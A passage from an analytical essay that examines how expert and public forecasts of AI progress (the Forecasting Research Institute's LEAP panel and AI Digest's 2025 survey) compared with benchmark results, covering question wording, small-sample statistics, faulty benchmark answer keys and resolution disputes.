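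Wave 1 had a smaller error in a table of blue-collar jobs, where the Institute printed the 2024 total as 4.53 million instead of 4.18 million. The wrong total implied growth of about 11% in a year, while the text below the table correctly gave 2.67%. Panelists who relied on the text would have had the correct growth rate, but nobody knows how many used the table.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

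The most disputed LEAP question, which titotal analysed, comes from Wave 1. Respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI at the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and able to compete with or surpass the best human minds in the rapid one. The average answers, which the Institute first reported as probabilities, were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

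Yarrow Bouchard first raised the objection in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), comparing the question to an election. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, rather than 55%.

A co-author of the report, writing on the forum in a personal capacity, defended the design, as described above, on the grounds that researchers can score a future vote. Bouchard found the design confusing and gave the example of asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. The true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption would seem to have to answer 100%.

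LEAP's scoring rule partly resolves this. The Institute scores single-number estimates by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the volcano, that average is 51%, which matches the probability of an eruption only because all the volcanologists would agree and be right. AI experts are unlikely to be unanimous in 2030. One forecaster might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it. Both should answer 23%, so a later reader can't tell their views apart. It is also unclear how many panelists considered squared error when answering.

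Bouchard was right about this, and by 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected both the white paper and the launch post.

Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot. In it, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a skilled person around eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered no option for less progress than that, and Bouchard worried that labelling it "slow" would push people towards higher expectations. The Institute's author answered that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

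That reply makes the problem look worse. If panelists disagreed about whether AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, their forecasts started from different baselines. The white paper's summary added to the confusion by describing slow progress as a plateau near current levels, which is hard to reconcile with the robots. The effect of the wording is unknown, and the Institute would have to test another version to measure it. The author said LEAP does include some tests of wording, with results to follow.

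Panelists also received an inaccurate description of the panel whose votes they were predicting. The question described it as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but the shares in the launch figures were about 22% and 20%. The error probably made little difference, because the Institute found only small differences between its expert groups.

In Wave 8 the Institute asked a similar question, this time requesting the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, under a definition it supplied. The median expert answered 80%, which is a forecast of the panel's judgment rather than of artificial general intelligence itself.

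### Wave 9 and the evidence on accuracy

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the slow and rapid scenarios again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Panelists did not have to predict a vote this time, but their answers still depend on what each of them takes "slow" to mean.

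Another Wave 9 question shows how much a resolution rule can matter. The median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Institute decided that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The question therefore remained open, although the order arguably supported panelists who had expected governments to step in soon.

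The Wave 8 and Wave 9 posts do not give accuracy scores for the panel. The early evidence of its accuracy comes from individual short-term questions, mostly about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the November and December 2025 wave, reports that AI systems had improved on benchmarks faster than most panelists expected in the near term.

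## Four benchmark questions put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute's claim that AI systems had improved faster than panelists expected was based mainly on one coding benchmark. Three other LEAP questions also have early results, and the results across all four are more mixed.

| Benchmark | Survey | Starting point | Median expert's forecast | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Wave 1, summer 2025 | 19% | 31% by the end of 2025, 75% by the end of 2030 | 29% in August 2025 |
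| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Wave 4, 20 November to 20 December 2025 | About 7% | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, after the survey closed |
| ForecastBench | Wave 5, published 23 February 2026 | Superforecasters ahead | AI ahead by 2030 | Statistical tie in July 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Wave 8, 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

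### FrontierMath

In Wave 1, the Institute asked the panel to forecast the highest percentage accuracy an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The question covered Tiers 1–3, which range from problems at the level of a strong undergraduate to ones that need a specialist. Half of these problems are in Tier 2. The question excluded the harder Tier 4, which Epoch AI was then adding.

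Panelists saw a baseline of 19%, which OpenAI's o4-mini had reached by 16 April 2025. For comparison, Murphy and colleagues cite a competition at MIT in which eight teams of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts tried 23 of the problems. The teams had internet access and four and a half hours, and the average team also scored 19%.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts' medians | Typical expert's own middle half | Median member of the public |
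|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27–38% | 23–41% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41–70% | 38–70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60–90% | 52–93% | 50% |

The third column shows how much the experts disagreed. The fourth shows how uncertain individual experts were, using the median of their 25th percentiles and the median of their 75th. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. About 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public.

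People with high forecasts mostly extrapolated. One had seen jumps of about five points every couple of months and expected them to get bigger as scores approached 50%, though Murphy and colleagues note that actual progress had been slightly slower. People with low forecasts often thought the fastest progress was over and scores would soon flatten.

In August 2025, after the panelists had answered, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29%, with a margin of error of three points. That was still the record score when the Institute published the forecasts on 10 November. The typical expert's forecast for the end of the year had a 25th percentile of 23.3% and a median of 31%. If probability is spread evenly between those two values, 29% was at about the 44th percentile of the forecast.

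The experts had done well up to that point, but the question had seven weeks left to run. Gemini had raised the record by ten points, and another gain of that size would have taken it to 39%, close to the typical expert's 75th percentile. A single release near the closing date could still change how accurate the forecasts looked, as Minerva's score on MATH did in 2022.

#### The corrected problems

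The errors that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026 are a bigger problem for the 2027 and 2030 forecasts. Under Epoch's rescaling, the highest achievable score on the old Tiers 1–3 was 57%, so old scores have to be divided by 0.57.

The baseline of 19% then becomes 33%, and Gemini's 29% becomes 51%. The public's forecast of 50% for 2030, which looked pessimistic in 2025, becomes 88%. The median expert forecast of 55% for 2027 becomes 96%, and the median expert forecast of 75% for 2030 can't be converted because it is higher than a perfect mathematician could have scored.

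The resolution rules make this worse because they would preserve the errors. The Institute had foreseen that Epoch AI might change the problems, and promised that it would then pay for an evaluation of the leading models on the original set from April 2025. This is normally a sensible precaution, since it stops a benchmark from becoming easier or harder after people have made their forecasts.

Under LEAP's scoring rule, the penalty on a median forecast is half its distance from the result. If an AI system solved every sound problem by the end of 2030 and scored 57% on the original set, an expert who had forecast 90% because she expected AI to master the benchmark would get a penalty of 16.5, and a member of the public who had forecast 50% would get 3.5. People who expected scores to flatten out would also seem to have been right, even though faulty answer keys caused the flattening.

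The ceiling is an estimate, and a model could occasionally get credit on a faulty problem by making the same mistake as the problem's author. If the Institute can't arrange an evaluation on the original problems, it can also turn to outside experts, who could take the errors into account. They would have a good case for doing so, because the panelists had no reason to think that over 40% of the problems were faulty.

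But the corrected set also has a problem, because the panelists' forecasts started from a baseline of 19%, and many would presumably have given higher numbers if they had seen 33%. If a model scores 90% on the corrected problems, comparing that with the published median of 75% would exaggerate the surprise. It is probably fairest to report the result on both sets and treat neither as a clean test of the 2030 forecasts.

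### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming competition problems. Its designers keep adding new ones so that models are less likely to have seen them during training. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones.

In Wave 4, the Institute asked panelists to forecast the best accuracy on the hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

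OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030 about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The timing mostly supports treating this as an advance prediction. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and the Institute says the score came later. However, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so anyone who answered in the last nine days could have tried it or read about it, unlike someone who answered in November. The published median combines forecasts from before and after the release.

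#### How much fifteen problems can show

A reader commented under the Institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems. The Institute doesn't give this number, but it fits the score, since five out of 15 is 33%. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, about three fewer than the result.

A set this small leaves a lot to luck. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 20%, meaning it would solve a fifth of a very large collection of similar problems. If its successes on different problems are independent, the number it solves out of 15 follows a binomial distribution, and its chance of solving at least five is

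P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σ C(15, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(15−k), summed over k = 0 to 4,

which is about 16%. One model in six with a true rate of 20% would therefore score 33% or more.

The "best score" rule increases the effect because developers and evaluators test many models and only the highest result counts. The table shows the chance that at least one model solves five or more problems.

| True success rate | One model | Best of ten equally good models |
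|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 (about 7%) | 0.2% | 2% |
| 14% | 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 16% | 83% |

If ten models all had a true rate of 20%, the best of them would score about 37% on average. The right-hand column somewhat overstates this effect because it assumes that the models' results are independent, but the models attempt the same 15 problems and tend to solve the same ones, which brings the best score closer to the true rate.

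The assumption is more realistic when the problems change. The Institute notes that later sets may produce lower scores but that the question will still resolve at 33% or more, so a lucky result in one quarter counts permanently. A model with a true rate of 20% that tries four different sets of 15 problems has a 51% chance of solving at least five in at least one of them, even if it never improves.

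Luck can't explain the whole result, though. According to the same comment, no earlier model had solved more than one of the 15 problems. If GPT-5.2 had a true success rate of one in 15, its chance of solving at least five would have been about 0.2%, and the chance that at least one of ten such models would do so is still only 2%. GPT-5.2's true rate was almost certainly higher than one in 15, but five successes out of 15 are compatible with anything from about 12% to 62% at the 95% confidence level. The bottom of that range is slightly below the experts' forecast.

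The commenter argued that overall progress was smaller than it looked from the scores. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two new ones. This is a good reason to doubt that AI had suddenly become five times better. But the argument compares one model with the combined successes of four, and someone who needs a problem solved doesn't know in advance which of the four to use.

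The median expert's forecast was too low for the question as written. A careful forecaster would have given a higher answer to allow for the small set and the many attempts. The result is much weaker evidence that the median expert had misjudged the underlying ability of AI systems by five years. Her median forecast also doesn't show how unlikely she thought a score of 33% was.

### ForecastBench

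ForecastBench, which the Institute runs, measures how accurately AI systems predict real events. Its "dataset questions" are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and its "market questions" come from platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold. The Institute compares the AI systems with superforecasters, whose predictions it last collected in 2024.

In Wave 5, LEAP panelists predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Informal predictions had varied even more. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes a podcast on which Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two.

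#### The dispute over the summary

The Institute's blog post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment objected that many superforecasters who gave early dates had also explained why an AI victory on this benchmark wouldn't mean much.

They had several reasons. The AI systems now answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty before comparing them. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data is a large advantage. The Institute also tests several systems every two weeks, and one respondent pointed out that one would eventually pass the mark by chance, which is the same problem as on LiveCodeBench Pro. By contrast, another superforecaster thought the last bit of improvement would be very hard for AI.

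Good Judgment is right that a reader of the blog post would miss most of this. But the post did say that people disagreed about the milestone's significance, and superforecasters did give the earliest median date. The complaint is therefore about the post's emphasis and doesn't change the forecasts. It also shows that forecasters who give an early date on a benchmark question may have a low opinion of the benchmark as much as a high opinion of AI.

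#### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The post doesn't directly address the complaint about Wave 5, but it acknowledges that the comparison relies on predictions from 2024 and becomes less reliable over time.

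The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The Institute tested whether superforecasters were more accurate than this system and obtained a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

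These figures mean the test did not find a clear difference, but they don't show that there is none. With few enough questions, even a considerably worse forecaster would be statistically indistinguishable from a better one. The Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. The Wave 5 question was about AI beating superforecasters, so these results make a date earlier than the median superforecaster's 2028 more plausible but don't yet show that 2028 was too late.

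On the narrower set of market questions, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The Institute considers these questions a better test of human-like judgment because many are about unusual events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, citing questions such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. It also notes that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so an AI system could do well on these questions by copying those prices.

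Good Judgment's other main objection is that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. This is a good reason not to treat the benchmark as a test of superforecasters at their best. The objection matters less for the LEAP forecasts, because the panelists predicted when AI would beat this particular score, whatever its weaknesses.

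Good Judgment also cites Metaculus, where professional forecasters had led AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly contest. Metaculus reports that its professionals led a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but that their lead had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 1.25 points by its latest spring season. The Institute, like Good Judgment, has an interest in the answer, since it wants people to take its benchmark seriously. The Metaculus result is useful because it comes from a separate contest and also suggests that the gap has nearly closed.

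The Institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. If the new human score is better than the old one, an AI system could beat the 2024 superforecasters but lose to those of 2026. Whether the milestone arrives before 2028 could then depend on which human score the Institute uses to settle the question.

### METR's 80% time horizon

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating that time to the AI system's chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

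When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The Institute asked what the longest would be by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3.

#### From a level to a growth rate

These numbers are easier to judge as doubling times. The superforecasters' median is a rise in the horizon from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, or log₂(3.5 / 1.5) = 1.22 doublings. Over the 255 days from 20 April to 31 December, that is one doubling every 255 / 1.22 = 209 days, or about seven months. The experts' median implies a doubling every 216 days, and the public's every 255.

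That was slow by recent standards. One expert in Wave 1 had written that METR's results implied growth of four to ten times a year, which means one doubling every 3.6 to 6 months. Murphy and colleagues thought the actual rate was probably in that range, though they stressed the uncertainty. Even at the slow end, the horizon would reach almost 4 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every 4.2 months, it would double twice by then and reach about 6 hours.

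The panel may have expected progress to slow down, but its forecasts could also be low because the question depends on what METR publishes. METR warns that it sometimes measures models long after release or skips them entirely, so a forecaster could expect AI systems to reach 6 hours in 2026 and still give a lower number for the best published measurement.

#### A result before the survey closed

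On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months of the year left.

If the horizon had grown smoothly from 1.5 hours in April to the superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours in December, it would have passed 3 hours 6 minutes around 24 November, about 200 days later than it did. However, the panelists forecast only the level at the end of the year. METR's record rises in steps when it measures a better model, so someone with a median of 3.5 hours could have expected one big step in the spring and little growth afterwards.

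The result was early for experts and superforecasters, but still below the level they expected for December. It had already exceeded the public's median forecast, by only six minutes. A final result of 3.5 hours would exactly match the median superforecaster's forecast for December, whatever that forecaster had expected in May.

The result of 8 May was good evidence that the panel's forecasts for December would prove too low, although the question remains open until then. For the year to end at 3.5 hours, the record could rise by only 13% in the remaining 237 days. If it kept doubling every 209 days from its new level, it would reach about 6.8 hours.

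The timing also makes it harder to say what the panel expected beforehand. Forecasts were frozen when the survey closed, three days after METR published the result. They may therefore include answers that people gave or revised after learning of the new record, even though the stated baseline was 1.5 hours. The Institute could fix this by publishing the medians of the answers it received before 8 May.

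On 19 April, the day before the survey opened, a Manifold market on the same measure, *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, gave an 86% chance that METR would report an 80% horizon of at least 3 hours during 2026. The market was small and used play money. Still, it suggests that some people who followed METR closely would not have been surprised by a 3-hour result, although it doesn't show whether they expected one as early as May.

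This may be consistent with the LEAP experts' median of 3.4 hours, which implies a chance above 50% of passing 3 hours. That chance could be 86% if most of the experts' uncertainty was about higher values.

#### When the horizon reaches eight hours

The Institute also asked when an AI system would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least 8 hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

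The experts' two answers imply very different rates of progress. If the horizon kept doubling every 216 days, as in their forecast for 2026, it would reach 8 hours in September 2027. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours during 2030 would mean doubling only about once every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' answers are much more consistent with each other, since their growth rate for 2026 would also lead to 8 hours in September 2027, only slightly before their median date.

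The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or many of them may have given a round date without working out the growth it required. The two medians may also have come from different people, so that no single expert held both views. If a system reaches 8 hours in late 2027, it will be years ahead of the experts' median date but almost exactly on the path implied by the group's forecast for 2026.

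## AI Digest's survey for 2025 and how it resolved

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to the public, invited anyone to record what they expected from AI by the end of 2025 in its online *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. It designed the survey with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, at a time when people were arguing about whether that progress was stalling. Respondents answered one set of questions, whereas LEAP recruits experts and pays them to answer repeatedly.

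The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional, and between 317 and 380 people answered each benchmark and revenue question.

### Who answered

The organisers recruited through X, their mailing list and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers, including Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, also shared their forecasts publicly, which may have led their followers to take part. Anyone who read those forecasts before answering was not forecasting fully independently.

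Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. Of these, 80% had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

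The survey's respondents expected fast progress, so their lack of surprise at a result is weak evidence that others expected it. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, just above the survey's median forecast of 40%. LEAP's experts answered about half a year later, when they knew more, but their median was 31%. A score of 40.7% would fall just below the typical LEAP expert's 75th percentile. Some of the gap between the two medians may come from the baselines, because LEAP showed its panel a best score of 19%, while AI Digest's later respondents saw OpenAI's own figure of 24%.

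AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, since the group was about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put the world roughly on track for its median date of 2030. But respondents with later dates scored slightly higher on the benchmark questions on average, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The 2025 results can't settle disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive, because two people can forecast the same benchmark scores and still differ by decades if one thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what matters.

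### Forecasts and results

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 hacking tasks from professional competitions. OSWorld tests simple jobs on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Measure | Best figure given at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
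|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |

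Two of the starting figures changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The medians in the table combine answers from before and after the announcement.

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, except on Cybench. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but generous for OSWorld. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

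The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents left and found two likely reasons. Some people had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The survey also used an outdated baseline. It gave the best Cybench score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, which the organisers didn't know. A forecaster who reached 62% by adding 27 points to the baseline would have said 72% if she had started from 45%. If she had reached 62% by multiplying the baseline, the same factor would have given about 80%, within two points of the result. The outdated baseline could therefore account for at least half of the error, although some respondents may have known about the higher score or ignored the baseline.

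The revenue question had a similar problem with its baseline, but correcting it explains less of the forecast error. The $4.7 billion baseline relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the year-end total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, still far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached. People who expected unusually fast progress in AI therefore underestimated the companies' sales growth, though they did well on most of the tests.

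### What the intervals add

Respondents could also give an 80% credible interval for each answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. The group was clearly overconfident about revenue.

Even on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points below the actual score of 82%, the score fell within the intervals of 91 of the 130 people who gave valid ones.

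This evidence is limited because only about 130 to 150 people gave valid intervals on each benchmark, a little over a third of those who answered the question. These people may also have been more careful forecasters than the rest, or at least more used to thinking in probabilities.

The other weakness is that all forecasts on a question were checked against the same result. If all 130 people had given the same interval on Cybench, the share of intervals containing the result would have been either 0% or 100%, however good their judgment. The 81% average over five related benchmarks therefore counts as at most about five observations rather than several hundred.

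### Carlini's test of overconfidence

A survey from the same winter gave a much worse picture. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked visitors to his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. People gave a probability for half of the questions, and a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer for the other half. He offered to email participants every January until 2030 to remind them of their forecasts.

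Ten weeks later, before any outcomes were known, Carlini (2025) showed in *AI forecasting retrospective* that many of the ranges had to be wrong. One question was what share of other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. People's ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them, which meant that at most half could be right, when 90% should have been.

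The method works for any set of intervals. If three people give ranges of 40–50, 60–70 and 80–90, at most one of them can be right, so their success rate can't exceed a third. This limit is useful because an analyst can calculate it on the day a survey closes. It shows that the group is overconfident but not which members are, and someone with a wide enough range may be perfectly calibrated.

Carlini reports the same overconfidence on all his questions. AI Digest's respondents did far better on benchmarks, but their task was easier. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of two to five, and anyone unsure how to give an interval could leave it out. Carlini's questions were also more ambiguous. His programming question did not name a contest, so two people with the same view of AI could give ranges that didn't overlap because they had different contests in mind. AI Digest's revenue figure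 of 57.7% suggests that its respondents could also be overconfident on questions that weren't about familiar benchmarks.

### How the organisers settled the questions

On three of the benchmarks, the figure used as the result didn't quite match the question. In the simplest case, Cybench, the survey specified the original 40 tasks, but according to Cotra, Anthropic had reproduced only 39, of which its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. Counting the missing task as a failure would give 80% and counting it as a success would give 82.5%, so the forecast error would be about as large either way.

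The RE-Bench question asked about all seven tasks, but the score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. If Gemini had averaged 0.7 on the other two, its overall score would have been 1.01, and if it had averaged 1.4, it would have been 1.21. The forecast of 1.1 would have been close in either case, but its near-exact match with the result is partly luck. Epoch AI also notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

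A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, according to Greg Burnham, whom Epoch AI quotes. The maintainers have since changed the instructions for another 10%, and 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the web. It is unknown whether these changes raised or lowered scores. If the update repaired tasks that no system could have completed, it would have raised scores without any improvement in AI, and some of the 12.6-point miss would come from the repairs. The changes also make it unsafe to conclude from the 72.6% result that AI systems had caught up with computer science students, who had completed 72.4% of the original tasks.

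The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would report a "High" score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under its safety framework by the end of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that tracked these risks differently. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question would resolve as ambiguous, but by the time the results came out, it had resolved Yes.

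The case for Yes is reasonable because the old framework's "High" level included giving people with basic training meaningful help to create such a threat, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met this standard, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI never gave a score on the scale that the question named. Under the Brier rule, resolving the question as Yes gives a penalty of 0.49 to someone who said 30% and 0.81 to someone who said 10%, while an ambiguous resolution would have given them no penalty. Epoch AI lists the question as one that forecasters underestimated, but one event with a 30% forecast and a disputed resolution is weak evidence for that.

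Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who had also taken part in the Hypermind contest, made these decisions and chose the scoring method. He had entered the survey himself and committed to keeping his entry anonymous on the leaderboard. The anonymity meant he couldn't gain publicly from a favourable ruling, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether his rulings favoured his forecasts.

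His colleagues did enter under their own names, and three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. There is no sign that he helped them. RE-Bench hurt the scores of two of the three most because they had expected faster progress, and a figure higher than 1.13 would have improved their results. But the leaderboard would be easier to trust if someone without an entry had settled the unclear cases.

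Forecasters could rank high in the survey and still get some questions wrong. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calls Cotra's and Wildeford's predictions for 2025 very accurate, and they finished 3rd and 14th. But Cotra says she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too low on revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. She still did better than nearly everyone else in the survey, most of whom also underestimated revenue.

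### Did faulty tests cause the SWE-bench miss?

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was clearly too high. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Many respondents had reasoned that laboratories work hard to improve their scores on it, and that scores usually rise quickly to about 90% once they start climbing.

Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in public software. A model writes a fix, and automated tests accept or reject it. If the tests reject correct fixes on enough problems, no model can score 88%, much as the faulty problems capped scores on FrontierMath.

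Epoch AI doubted this explanation, partly because of an earlier review. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 problems that none of the five best systems at the time had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to the other unsolved problems gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and extending it to problems that only one or two systems had solved gave about 10%. If no more than about 10% of the problems were invalid, a system could still have scored 88%.

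In February 2026 OpenAI published a larger audit. It covered the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). Most of the faulty tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

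If nobody could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The forecast of 88% would have been unreachable, and the best model, at 80.9%, would have solved almost every sound problem. The forecasters' error would then have come almost entirely from overestimating the benchmark's quality rather than the models' ability.

But models pass some of the faulty problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, a model that solved them and every problem without a known fault would score about 90%, which is above the forecast.

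GPT-5.2 also failed at least 44 problems in which OpenAI had found nothing wrong. The record was 80.9%, so GPT-5.2 must have failed at least 95 of the 500 problems, and at most 51 of those could be faulty. Solving 36 more problems would have been enough to raise a score of 80.9% to 88%, so the faulty tests made a high score harder to reach but can't account for the whole shortfall.

Later scores confirm that 88% was possible. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for its Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Even if Mythos solved every problem without a known fault, it must also have passed about 50 of the 82 faulty ones. The score surprised people who followed the benchmark closely, including one commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview system card* who had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and hadn't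 been sure that 93.9% was attainable.

A model can pass a faulty test by guessing the missing detail or by remembering it from training. When GPT-5.2 solved one such problem, its written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which mentioned the parameter the tests required. Memory could therefore explain part of the later rise too. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, gives two reasons to think it doesn't explain everything. Anthropic says the gains remain after it filters out problems the model may have memorised, and the model's score also rose from 53.4% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test on which OpenAI had found less evidence of memorisation. That test may also have faults, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit to look for them.

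Forecasters may also have overestimated because they started from too high a baseline. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues excluded that score because, by their account, it was the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. The best eligible score at the end of 2024 was about 62%. Someone who added 16 points to 71.7% would have forecast 88%, while adding 16 points to 62% gives 78%, slightly below the result.

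The median forecast was seven points too high for December 2025, but a model had passed it by the following April. The o3 figure and tests that rejected correct fixes may both have contributed to the error, but the available data don't show how much each did.

The tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review in which four maintainers of software that some of the problems came from looked at fixes that had passed the tests, and often would not have accepted them. This doesn't affect how accurate 88% was as a forecast of the score, but a respondent who expected AI systems to produce acceptable fixes for 88% of the problems was further from the truth than the seven-point gap suggests.

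## The o3 announcement in the middle of the 2025 survey

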